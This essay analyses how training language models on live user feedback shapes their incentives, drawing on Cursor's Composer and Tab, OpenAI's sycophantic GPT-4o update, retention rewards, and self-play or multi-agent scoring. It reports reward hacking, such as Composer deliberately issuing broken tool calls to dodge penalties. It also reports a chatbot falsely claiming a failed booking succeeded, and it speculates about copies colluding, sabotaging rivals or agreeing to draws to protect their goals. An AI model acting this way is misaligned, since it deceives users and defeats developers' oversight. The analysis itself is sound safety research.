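| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Five major updates in about a year | Thumbs up or down, as one reward among several |
| Cursor's Composer | About five hours | Reactions to the agent's work, including its edits |
| Cursor's Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Whether the programmer accepts a suggestion |

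Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

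so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25 per cent. The real reward also takes into account the length of the suggestion and the chance to show further ones elsewhere in the code.

Cursor uses a policy gradient, which gives an accurate update only for actions chosen by the version being updated. The company therefore has to release the new version after each step to collect usable data, so it wants short cycles. It reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the acceptance rate rose almost entirely because the model left out suggestions they would have rejected.

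Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, uses software to convert them into rewards, and trains all the model's weights. Cursor then runs automatic tests on the new checkpoint, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if they show no significant decline. The process takes about five hours. The product page for a later version, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, still advertises an improved checkpoint several times a day.

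For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran an *A/B test*, in which different users get different versions. Edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or error margins.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad scores

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward. At first, the software threw away any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail.

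Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task that the agent completes 30 per cent of the time, a genuine attempt receives −0.4 on average. A broken call receives no reward and causes no update, but each failed attempt makes genuine attempts less likely, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second gap concerned clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits, so Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions instead. Jackson and colleagues want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but their reward never began to discourage questions, and without a correction the agent would have edited less and less. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. In the earlier sales summary example, scoring each reply separately encouraged a chatbot to guess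 when it should have asked. Composer's reward had the opposite bias, because a bad edit lowered the reward and a question didn't.

Both tricks improved Composer's reward within the interaction, so they aren't evidence that it was trying to influence later users or later training data. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work is bad. That is plausible for code, since users can see whether it runs, but less plausible where users like being misled.

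### What one update leaves out

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Tab's objective as a single-step reward, averaged over the situations in which the model has to act. Their formula treats those situations as given. In a live product, however, they depend partly on what the model did before. Let $d_\theta(s)$ be the share of requests of type $s$ once users have adjusted to a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\bar r_\theta(s)$ be the average reward the model earns on them. The long-run average reward is

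$$J(\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\bar r_\theta(s)$$

and the direction that would raise it fastest has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\nabla \bar r_\theta(s) \;+\; \sum_s \bar r_\theta(s)\,\nabla d_\theta(s)$$

The first sum covers responding better to the requests that arrive, and the second covers changing who asks and what they ask for, so that high rewards become easier to get. For Krueger and colleagues' news site, the second sum would include the benefit of driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

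A plain policy gradient on each interaction estimates only the first sum, so repeating the loop every two hours doesn't by itself make training far-sighted. The current version may change users whom the next version will meet, but the gradient gives its choices no credit for that. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a measurement of any product.

The credit window depends on when feedback arrives, so a short release cycle does not shorten it. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours between messages, after which users will judge a complete result. The incentivized episode would then grow with the task, even if Cursor kept releasing a checkpoint every five hours.

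Some live systems are designed to account for the later effects of their decisions. When the ride company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, the trip changes the driver's location and therefore which matches are available afterwards. Behdin and colleagues describe a system that Lyft deployed in 2021, which continually updates its estimates of the value of such decisions. They report that it brought in over $30 million of additional revenue a year. Lyft wants its system to move drivers around a city, but a chatbot trained in the same way would get credit for changing people's opinions.

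### Choosing a version by its later results

Choosing which versions to release is an outer loop, like population-based training, so it can select for effects that the updates don't reward. The following example is inferred and uses invented numbers, because none of the companies has published such a test.

Version A of a coding assistant explains its edits. Version B spends part of each reply encouraging programmers to accept edits without reading them. At first this annoys people and lowers B's acceptance rate by two percentage points. After a few weeks, programmers who use only B have stopped checking its edits, which raises the rate by eight points.

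| How the developer compares the versions | A's acceptance rate | B's acceptance rate | Version kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first week | 60 | 58 | A |
| In the fourth week, each version with its own users | 60 | 66 | **B** |
| In the fourth week, with a version picked at random for each request | 64 | 62 | A |

In the last row, every programmer spends half the time with B and picks up half the habit, which benefits both versions equally. B's score is still reduced by two points, so it loses. Random assignment works like Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, and it is easy to do if the software can switch versions between requests. Lyft's *switchback* experiments, which alternate between policies in live use, have a similar effect, because each policy starts from the situation the other left. The protection weakens if a policy stays in place long enough to benefit from its own changes.

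Ordinary updates can work against selection. In the example, every update to B pushes it towards A's behaviour, because the encouragement lowers acceptance today. Choosing one of two versions also provides much less information than millions of separate rewards. Carlsmith's guess that outer loops have a much weaker influence than updates therefore seems reasonable for a company that releases five versions a year.

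Cursor makes far more decisions, up to four or five a day, but it can't wait four weeks for the results of each. Its release check also relies on fixed tests, and a model can't raise its score on those by influencing its users. The risk would be greater if a company ran several lines of models with separate users for months and then continued only the most successful line.

### Outputs that produce more of themselves

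Some developers train a model on the replies that users accepted, without giving it negative examples. If two styles of answer start out in the proportions $q$ and $1-q$, and users accept them at rates $a$ and $b$, the proportion of the first style in the next training set is

$$q' = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the first style by $a/b$. If users accept that style 60 per cent of the time and its rival 50 per cent, it can rise from 10 per cent of all answers to about 41 per cent in ten rounds. The process described so far selects only for immediate approval.

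A style can also spread without users preferring it, if its use leads the assistant to use it again. Suppose programmers like two ways of writing code equally well, but one tends to leave long templates in the project. The assistant later reads the templates and continues in the same style. If this makes the style 10 per cent more common relative to the other in each round of training, it grows from half of the training examples to 72 per cent in ten rounds. Because the same weights handle every request, the style may then appear in projects that never contained the templates.

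A policy gradient with a suitable baseline wouldn't add to this growth, since equally popular styles would get the same average multiplier. Imitating accepted outputs, by contrast, copies what is frequent as well as what is good. This is also an inference from the method, and the numbers only illustrate how it would work. The effect doesn't require the model to have a goal of spreading its style, so a test for long-term goals could miss it.

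### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a safety-trained Llama model talk with simulated users. They collected the conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, trained the model on them and repeated the process with the new version. Most conversations lasted one or two turns.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad feedback if the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support in harmful habits such as drug use, and within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging those habits. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their described traits and behaved properly with everyone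 else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model.

The users in this experiment were simulated and often described as gullible, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is among real users. It does show that a short credit window gives little protection when the reward is the user's own approval. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but they attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about how dangerous longer horizons are.

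A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which also involved memory and fresher data.

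Before release, the automatic tests looked good and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It completed the release on 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began fully reverting to the older version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

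In this process, user approval served as a reward during training and then as a reason to release the result. Checking approval before release couldn't correct for rewarding it in training, because a model that had learned to win approval would also do well on that check. Williams and colleagues' experiment has the same feature. They report results for the training round with the highest reward, since a developer would probably choose that version too. An outer loop can therefore do harm without a long horizon, by repeating the mistake made in the updates.

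In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that users come to regret. But if later satisfaction becomes a reward, training also rewards the model for changing what satisfies users. OpenAI's other changes don't have this drawback. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B results look good.

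### Whose data enters the loop

When a ChatGPT user opts out of training, OpenAI no longer uses their chats to train the next version, but they still talk to a model trained on other users' chats. Opting out could also skew the feedback if cautious users do it more often, because the remaining approval would come from people who are easier to please.

Even a company's own staff can find it hard to trace whether data from a product reached a model. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers had found a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX introduced a personal agent that August. Without reliable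 records of which data trained which model, a developer can't tell where the effects of an interaction end.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually finish safety training and testing before release, so safety training comes after whatever the model learned earlier. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that training on deployment removes this "last-mover advantage". The later updates reward success at whatever job the model is doing, and nobody has chosen those jobs for their effect on its character. The essay compares this to people becoming less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward billable hours.

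The argument also applies to tests. In her talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single model that doesn't change. Composer's automatic tests can run on every checkpoint, but expert trials are harder to fit into a five-hour cycle. At OpenAI in 2025, expert trials were the only check that gave any sign of the problem.

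Leaving dangerous material out of a model's original training data also becomes less useful, because the model can learn from it later. An attacker could supply the material a piece at a time, which is harder to catch than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning. A monitor that checks an agent's work may also lose its value if the agent learns from the monitor's scores, because training teaches the agent to get past it.

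One proposed remedy is to add some safety training back at the end, such as a short round of character training before each day's release. But when Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into every round of training, making up as much as three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour barely fell. The model's scores on standard safety tests did improve, which would have made the problem harder to notice. They used small models and rewarded the harmful behaviour directly, so newer methods may work better, but a developer can't assume that a fixed amount of safety training will cancel out the effects of a bad reward.

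Another proposal is to withhold the update whenever a monitor rejects an output, and have the model try again until the monitor approves. The retry matters because merely discarding the rejected attempt would recreate the gap that Composer exploited with broken tool calls. Filtering can also leave a subtler version of the problem. When Williams and colleagues removed conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about the failed booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

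### The case for continued training

Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed model is not the safer choice. The world changes after release, so a fixed model either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. They also suggest that a continual learner could adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch. Their case is strongest for something like a robot arm whose joints wear out, and weaker for a chatbot's values, because a person who decides when to retrain the chatbot is also a safeguard. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

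The main benefit for alignment would be speed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that developers could quickly retrain a model that behaves badly in a new situation, which might work better than adding another line to its instructions. A model that remembers its past actions could also explain them more accurately, if it is honest. The essay cautions that methods good at teaching new skills on the job may be worse at teaching values.

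When Composer was asking needless questions, Cursor saw the rate of edits falling, changed the reward and could have a corrected model in use within hours. The same speed would spread an unnoticed fault to every user within the day. Cursor knew to check the edit rate, while OpenAI had months between updates but no measure of sycophancy.

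## Do retention and other delayed measures lengthen the horizon?

Cursor could see its edit rate fall within hours, but many results that companies care about take days or months to appear. A *delayed measure* is a score that depends on what happens after an interaction has ended. Examples include whether a user renews a subscription, whether code is still in place weeks later (Cursor already counts edits that stay in the code), and whether a patient who asked for advice is healthier a year later. The most common is the *retention metric*, which tracks whether users come back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) defines day-30 retention as the share of users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

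A developer can use a delayed measure directly as a reward, train on a short-term *proxy* that predicts it, or use it to decide which version to release. All three can favour a model that brings people back, but they don't all lengthen the incentivized episode.

### One spreadsheet, two replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a spreadsheet gives the wrong total. The chatbot can *solve* the problem by correcting the formula and explaining the mistake. Or it can *tease*, by patching today's total and adding that it has noticed something else worrying, which it will go through tomorrow. The numbers are invented:

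| What the developer measures | When the result arrives | Solve | Tease | Favoured reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's rating out of 10 | At once | 8 | 7 | Solve |
| Share of users who return the next day | The next day | 30% | 50% | **Tease** |
| A forecast of that share, based on the chat | At once | 35% | 45% | **Tease** |
| Share of spreadsheets that still add up | After a month | 95% | 40% | Solve |
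| Share of users who renew their subscription | After three months | 60% | 50% | Solve |

If the reward is whether the user actually returns tomorrow, the update for today's reply can't be made until then. When the chatbot teases half the time and solves half the time, the average multiplier is +0.1 for teasing and −0.1 for solving. Rewarding the user's return lengthens the incentivized episode from one chat to a day.

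If the reward is the forecast, the multipliers are +0.05 and −0.05, and they arrive immediately. As with an overseer's forecasts, the episode is still the chat by Carlsmith's definition, but training pushes the chatbot towards teasing because the forecasting model has learned from earlier users which endings bring people back. The episode remains a single chat only while the forecasting model is fixed. If the developer keeps refitting that model to users who have talked to the current chatbot, those users' later visits affect the chatbot's updates, with the effect spread over all similar replies.

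If developers choose which version to release by its return rate, a version that always teases beats one that always solves, with a rate of 50 per cent against 30. This choice doesn't credit any single reply, so the incentivized episode for the updates stays the same. But the horizon of the outer loop, in which developers choose between versions, is as long as the test.

Measuring renewals also favours solving, even though the horizon is three months instead of a day. A measure's horizon is separate from whether it rewards good behaviour.

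### Rewarding the next visit

The short-video app Kuaishou uses return directly as a reward. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a recommender to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next. Within a session there is no discounting. Between sessions, $\gamma$ is 0.95 in the live system, so the gap after the fifteenth session still counts about half as much as the gap after the first. For someone who opens the app once a day, that is two weeks away. Credit clearly crosses the boundary between sessions here, and the incentivized episode has no sharp end.

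In a simulator built from the app's logs, users returned after 2.001 days on average when $\gamma$ was zero and the system counted only the next gap. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the average fell to 1.961 days, and further techniques cut it to 1.892. In the live app, Cai and colleagues compared the full system with a standard method for tuning recommendations. After about 100 days, users of the full system were opening the app 0.45 per cent more often, and there were 0.2 per cent more daily users. Next-day retention rose by only 0.053 per cent, though the company treats a change of 0.01 per cent as significant. The live system also rewarded watch time and interactions such as likes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon.

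This recommender has little room to scheme because it only sets eight weights, which determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and other signals count when the software ranks videos. It can learn that some users return sooner when comments count for more, but it can't write to them. A chatbot trained on the same reward would have more room to scheme because it could choose every word it sends to users.

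Return is also a very noisy reward. If a change in a chatbot's replies raises next-day return from 40 to 41 per cent, a developer needs about 38,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a standard test. Public events and weekends affect return too. Cai and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing each gap between visits by its predicted length, and train separate policies for more and less active users.

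### Predicting return from today's behaviour

Because of this noise, other companies reward early signs of return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an app for collecting images, chose its signs. The researchers studied people who had used the app on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour that came before at least three active days in each of the next two. About 4 per cent of these users made that change. Using roughly a thousand candidate signals, a model could rank a user who became active above one who didn't about 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

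On Pinterest, saving pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted later activity. Skimming many topics seemed to predict it too, but the relationship reversed once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen. Pinterest then trained its ranking models to predict useful actions later in the session, such as saves and downloads, and moved pins that tend to lead to them up the page. A pin therefore gets credit for actions later in the same session, even though the target was activity over the next two weeks. Retention still affects the ranking, but more slowly, because Pinterest chooses how much weight to give these predictions partly by their effect on retention. In a live test, one reward of this kind raised weekly users by 0.1 per cent.

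Pinterest tried another proxy, penalising pins that people opened for less than a second without going on to do anything useful. Results on the home feed improved overall, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement trending downwards among less active users. The researchers found that half a second was a better threshold for this group, and after they changed it, the trends were positive for both less active and more active users. A signal that predicts return in old data may stop predicting it for some people once the system acts on it, and here the problem showed up only in the delayed measure.

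Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends and fictional characters, tried proxies on a chatbot in 2023. For each message, a six-billion-parameter model wrote four replies, and a small reward model picked the one most likely to get a certain response. Irvine and colleagues compared three such reward models with having none, using separate groups of new users:

| The reward model predicts that the user will… | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
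|---|---|---|
| continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The chatbot's weights never changed, so selecting among its replies gave it no incentivized episode. The reward models were based only on what users did within the same conversation, yet retention a month later rose substantially, with error margins of about 4.5 percentage points. The reward model that predicted whether users would keep talking lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected seems to have mattered more for retention than keeping users in the chat. The study didn't measure whether the users who returned were better off.

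### Return as a release test

Irvine and colleagues point out that a retention test needs each user to stay with one version throughout. Developers therefore can't protect the comparison by picking a version at random for each request, as in the earlier coding-assistant example, and each version keeps the full benefit of any habits it creates.

OpenAI has used return rates in this way. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company by April 2025. Engineers had made many candidates for that month's GPT-4o update, which turned out to be sycophantic. According to four employees, the chosen candidate stood out in live tests partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily.

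That August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether users get what they came for. It said it also checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 per cent increase in daily users by the end of the year.

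These accounts show that OpenAI tested whether users came back and treated this as a business goal, but not that it rewarded the model for it in training. The return measure could have corrected for the reward based on users' ratings, since it tracks what users do after they give their approval, but over the length of the test it agreed with the ratings.

### Do users learn what served them?

The best argument for delayed measures is that users later find out whether a reply helped them. A flattering reply may win a thumbs-up today, but a user whose business plan then fails has a reason to go elsewhere. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says that users whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe for longer. The spreadsheet user would find out within a month which reply had worked.

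*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument some support but also shows a way it can fail. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were to talk to a Llama model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the more distant versions. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. A developer who asked for ratings after a month would therefore measure much less of the initial appeal.

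Signs of wanting to come back, however, increased over the month. Participants became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by almost 6 points, but their emotional and social health was no better. Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. A measure based on return would count these people as successes if they came back. But the study scheduled the conversations, so it measured people's intentions and feelings, not whether they would have come back unprompted.

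People may also fail to notice that they have had bad advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. Participants answered straight after the chat, so some might have changed their minds later. But a person who never apologises may not find out what an apology would have achieved.

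Heavy use is also a poor sign of benefit. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT over four weeks and found no significant differences between the groups. But the heaviest users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. *Frictionless Love* (2026) likewise links AI companions to signs of behavioural addiction. These are associations, and it may be that lonely people use chatbots more.

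Some companion apps keep users by design. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit that found manipulative farewell messages, meant to keep users who have said they want to leave. One app, Flourish, had none, so the practice is avoidable. None of these studies trained a chatbot on whether people came back, so it is still unknown how strongly such training would encourage dependence.

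### Telling a good measure from a manipulative one

A developer can ask whether a measure would rise if users came to need the assistant more but were no better off. Return rates would rise, and so would renewals, though less easily, because paying is a more deliberate choice than opening an app. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, and that some of them protested. Their loyalty alone doesn't show whether the model was helping them or had made them dependent.

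Delayed measures also differ in whether they can count a user who leaves for good as a success. Someone who learns to fix spreadsheets may never need the chatbot again, and their leaving lowers retention but not the share of spreadsheets that add up. A clinic could likewise follow up every patient who asked the assistant for advice, including those who stopped using it. If the clinic counted only those who stayed, the assistant could raise its score by driving away patients who were likely to remain ill.

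Code retention is a weaker measure than it sounds, since code may remain only because nobody has checked it. Tests that are run weeks later, and that the agent can't see or edit, would be harder to game.

None of these precautions shortens the horizon. If a medical assistant is rewarded for a patient's health after a year, the incentivized episode lasts a year, and training favours anything the assistant does in that time that improves the result. This includes giving good advice, but also frightening the patient into exercising or discouraging them from seeing a doctor who disagrees with it.

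A developer who wants to learn from a delayed result without giving the model an incentive to influence it can keep the result out of the reward and use it only as a minimum standard for release. A version whose patients do badly would fail, but scoring far above the standard would bring no advantage. Some selection would remain, because versions that influence patients could pass more often, but the developer would not be choosing the version that influences them most.

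## What is an episode among copies of the same model?

Rewarding delayed results makes an episode longer. When several copies of a model work at once, the developer also has to decide how wide the episode is, meaning which copies' results count towards the update for an action. The developer can score each copy alone, score the copies against each other or give them all the same reward. This choice affects whether training encourages the copies to help one another. The copies usually share weights, so behaviour that one copy's reward reinforces becomes more likely in all of them.

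### Playing against itself

In *self-play*, one model takes both sides of a game. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models this way on noughts and crosses, a small version of poker and a negotiation game. The prompt tells the model which player it is. At the end, player 0 receives a reward $R_0$ of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and player 1 receives $R_1 = -R_0$. The update is then proportional to

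$$\sum_{t \in T_0} (R_0 - b_0)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, 0) \;+\; \sum_{t \in T_1} (R_1 - b_1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, 1)$$

where $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the two players' turns and $y_t$ is the reply on turn $t$. Both rewards change the shared weights, but each counts only for the moves of the player who earned it. After a win for player 0, the update makes player 0's moves more likely and player 1's less likely.

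The baselines $b_0$ and $b_1$ are running averages for each game and seat, so a player gets no credit just for moving first. The models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps when they were trained without separate baselines. Training with separate baselines raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5.

The two rewards always add up to zero, making the game *zero-sum*, and this limits collusion. If player 0 leaks its cards, it loses whatever player 1 gains, so training makes the leak less likely. In a *common-payoff* game, both players receive the same reward, so training reinforces the leak whenever it raises that reward. This is useful if the copies are solving a puzzle together, but if the scorer has a flaw that takes two players to exploit, training will also reinforce a private code for exploiting it.

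Under zero-sum scoring, two copies could still agree to always draw. Each would earn 0, which is also the average for equally matched players. Their multipliers would be zero, so the games would leave the weights unchanged, which a model that wanted to protect its current goals might value. A copy that broke the agreement and won would get credit for its winning moves, but training can't make this correction if the model never tries to win. This is an inference from the formula. In noughts and crosses, such an agreement would be hard to spot because perfect play also ends in a draw.

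### Setting the task and solving it

A model can also play against itself by inventing problems to solve. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model both sets and solves programming puzzles, and software checks the answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The setter earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if every attempt fails. If one attempt in four succeeds, the setter earns 0.75, and if three succeed, it earns 0.25. The setter therefore loses reward if it makes a task easier to help the solver, as long as the solver could already solve it sometimes.

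The setter's incentivized episode includes what other copies do after it has finished writing, because their attempts determine its reward. The solver's episode doesn't include the setter's reward. In training, each response gets only the reward for its own role, although Zhao and colleagues write the overall objective as a weighted sum over both roles. Taken literally, that objective would also reward the setter for the solver's success, which would weaken the setter's incentive to choose hard tasks.

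Zhao and colleagues want the setter's reward to capture how much the model will improve by training on the task. In the system they built, they predict this improvement only from how often the current solver succeeds, and no later version's results enter the update. If the reward depended on a later version's success, as their aim seems to suggest, the episode would extend across a weight update.

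Later systems mostly keep the roles opposed. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one role tries to lower the reward that the other tries to raise. *Search Self-play* (2025) also needs some cooperation, because a hard search question is useful only if the solver can answer it when given the right documents. Training the roles to compete and cooperate at the same time was inefficient, so the developers filter the questions instead of rewarding cooperation.

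Giving the two roles separate rewards doesn't keep their habits separate. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes the setter's and solver's objectives as coupled only through the pool of training tasks and the setter's reward for stumping the current solver. Shared weights also link the roles. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains the two roles alternately, counts this as an advantage because practice at writing problems improves the model's solutions, and practice at solving them improves the problems it writes. An unwanted habit could spread from one role to the other in the same way.

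### Parallel attempts at one prompt

GRPO compares several attempts at one prompt, so the competitors are copies too. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model from Moonshot AI, describes a related method that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. With $K$ attempts, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j = \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

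The other copies' rewards enter with a minus sign. Suppose the first of four attempts finds a solution and the other three would fail without help:

| What the first attempt does | Rewards | Group average | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the solution to itself | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Helps the second attempt succeed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helps all the others succeed | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

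Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but helping still lowers the first attempt's advantage, from about 1.73 to 1. Without that division, the advantage of the attempt that receives help rises from −0.25 to 0.5. As with the shared cache, training therefore rewards using help but not giving it.

The minus sign is normally harmless. If the attempts run in isolation, none can change the others' rewards, and the average is only a baseline. The formula penalises help and rewards sabotage only when copies can reach each other, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board in July 2026. If two of four attempts have succeeded, either could raise its advantage from 0.5 to 0.75 by making the other fail. The effect of helping or harming one rival is $1/K$, so it shrinks in larger groups, to about 0.016 in a group of 64.

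Giving all four attempts the group's total reward reverses the incentive. But subtracting the group's own average would then leave every attempt with zero, so the developer needs a different baseline. Suppose the software instead subtracts the average total of similar groups, which is one success. The first attempt then gets 0 if it keeps its solution to itself and +1 if it helps the second attempt succeed. If it helps, the two attempts that still fail also get +1, although they contributed nothing.

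Group scoring can't discourage copies from sharing solutions if they all do it. When any copy that finds a solution always shares it with the rest, each group either succeeds completely or fails completely, so every advantage is zero. Training penalizes sharing only when some copies share and others don't.

### A team with an orchestrator

In many agent teams, one instance, the *orchestrator*, divides a project among subagents and combines their reports. The members don't have to be copies of the same model. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests teams in which the orchestrator can choose a different model for each subagent.

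Developers can reward each subtask or the whole project. Suppose a subagent has to look up a company's sales and finds only an unreliable source. It can report the figure plainly or add a warning that leads the orchestrator to check. With invented numbers:

| What the developer rewards | Plain report | Report with a warning | Favoured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subtask, as graded on its own | 0.9 | 0.7 | Plain |
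| The success of the whole project | 0.5 | 0.8 | With a warning |

Rewarding subagents for the project's success encourages useful warnings, but it can also encourage collusion. If one subagent reviews another's work and both earn reward when the project passes, the reviewer gains by approving any flaw that the final scorer will miss. It would be safer to score the reviewer separately, for instance on whether it finds errors the developer planted.

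In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) labelled the reward design of 51 works, including training methods and benchmarks. Ten used a shared reward, four individual rewards and fifteen a hybrid. Zhang picked the works by hand, so these counts don't show how common each design is. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their coding agents run in parallel, but not whether they train the agents to coordinate, so Zhang treats Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator.

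Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on earlier checkpoints whose weights stayed fixed, and the software treated their reports as observations, much like the output of a search tool. According to the technical report, this avoids a problem with credit, because a correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

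$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the result of the whole task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, since it otherwise tends to do everything itself. That reward alone could lead it to create many pointless subagents, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. An orchestrator could presumably raise this term too, by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that only the overall result counts by the end.

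Training also limits the number of *critical steps*, which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage:

$$C = \sum_k \bigl(o_k + \max_j u_{k,j}\bigr)$$

Here $o_k$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $k$, and $u_{k,j}$ is the number that subagent $j$ takes.

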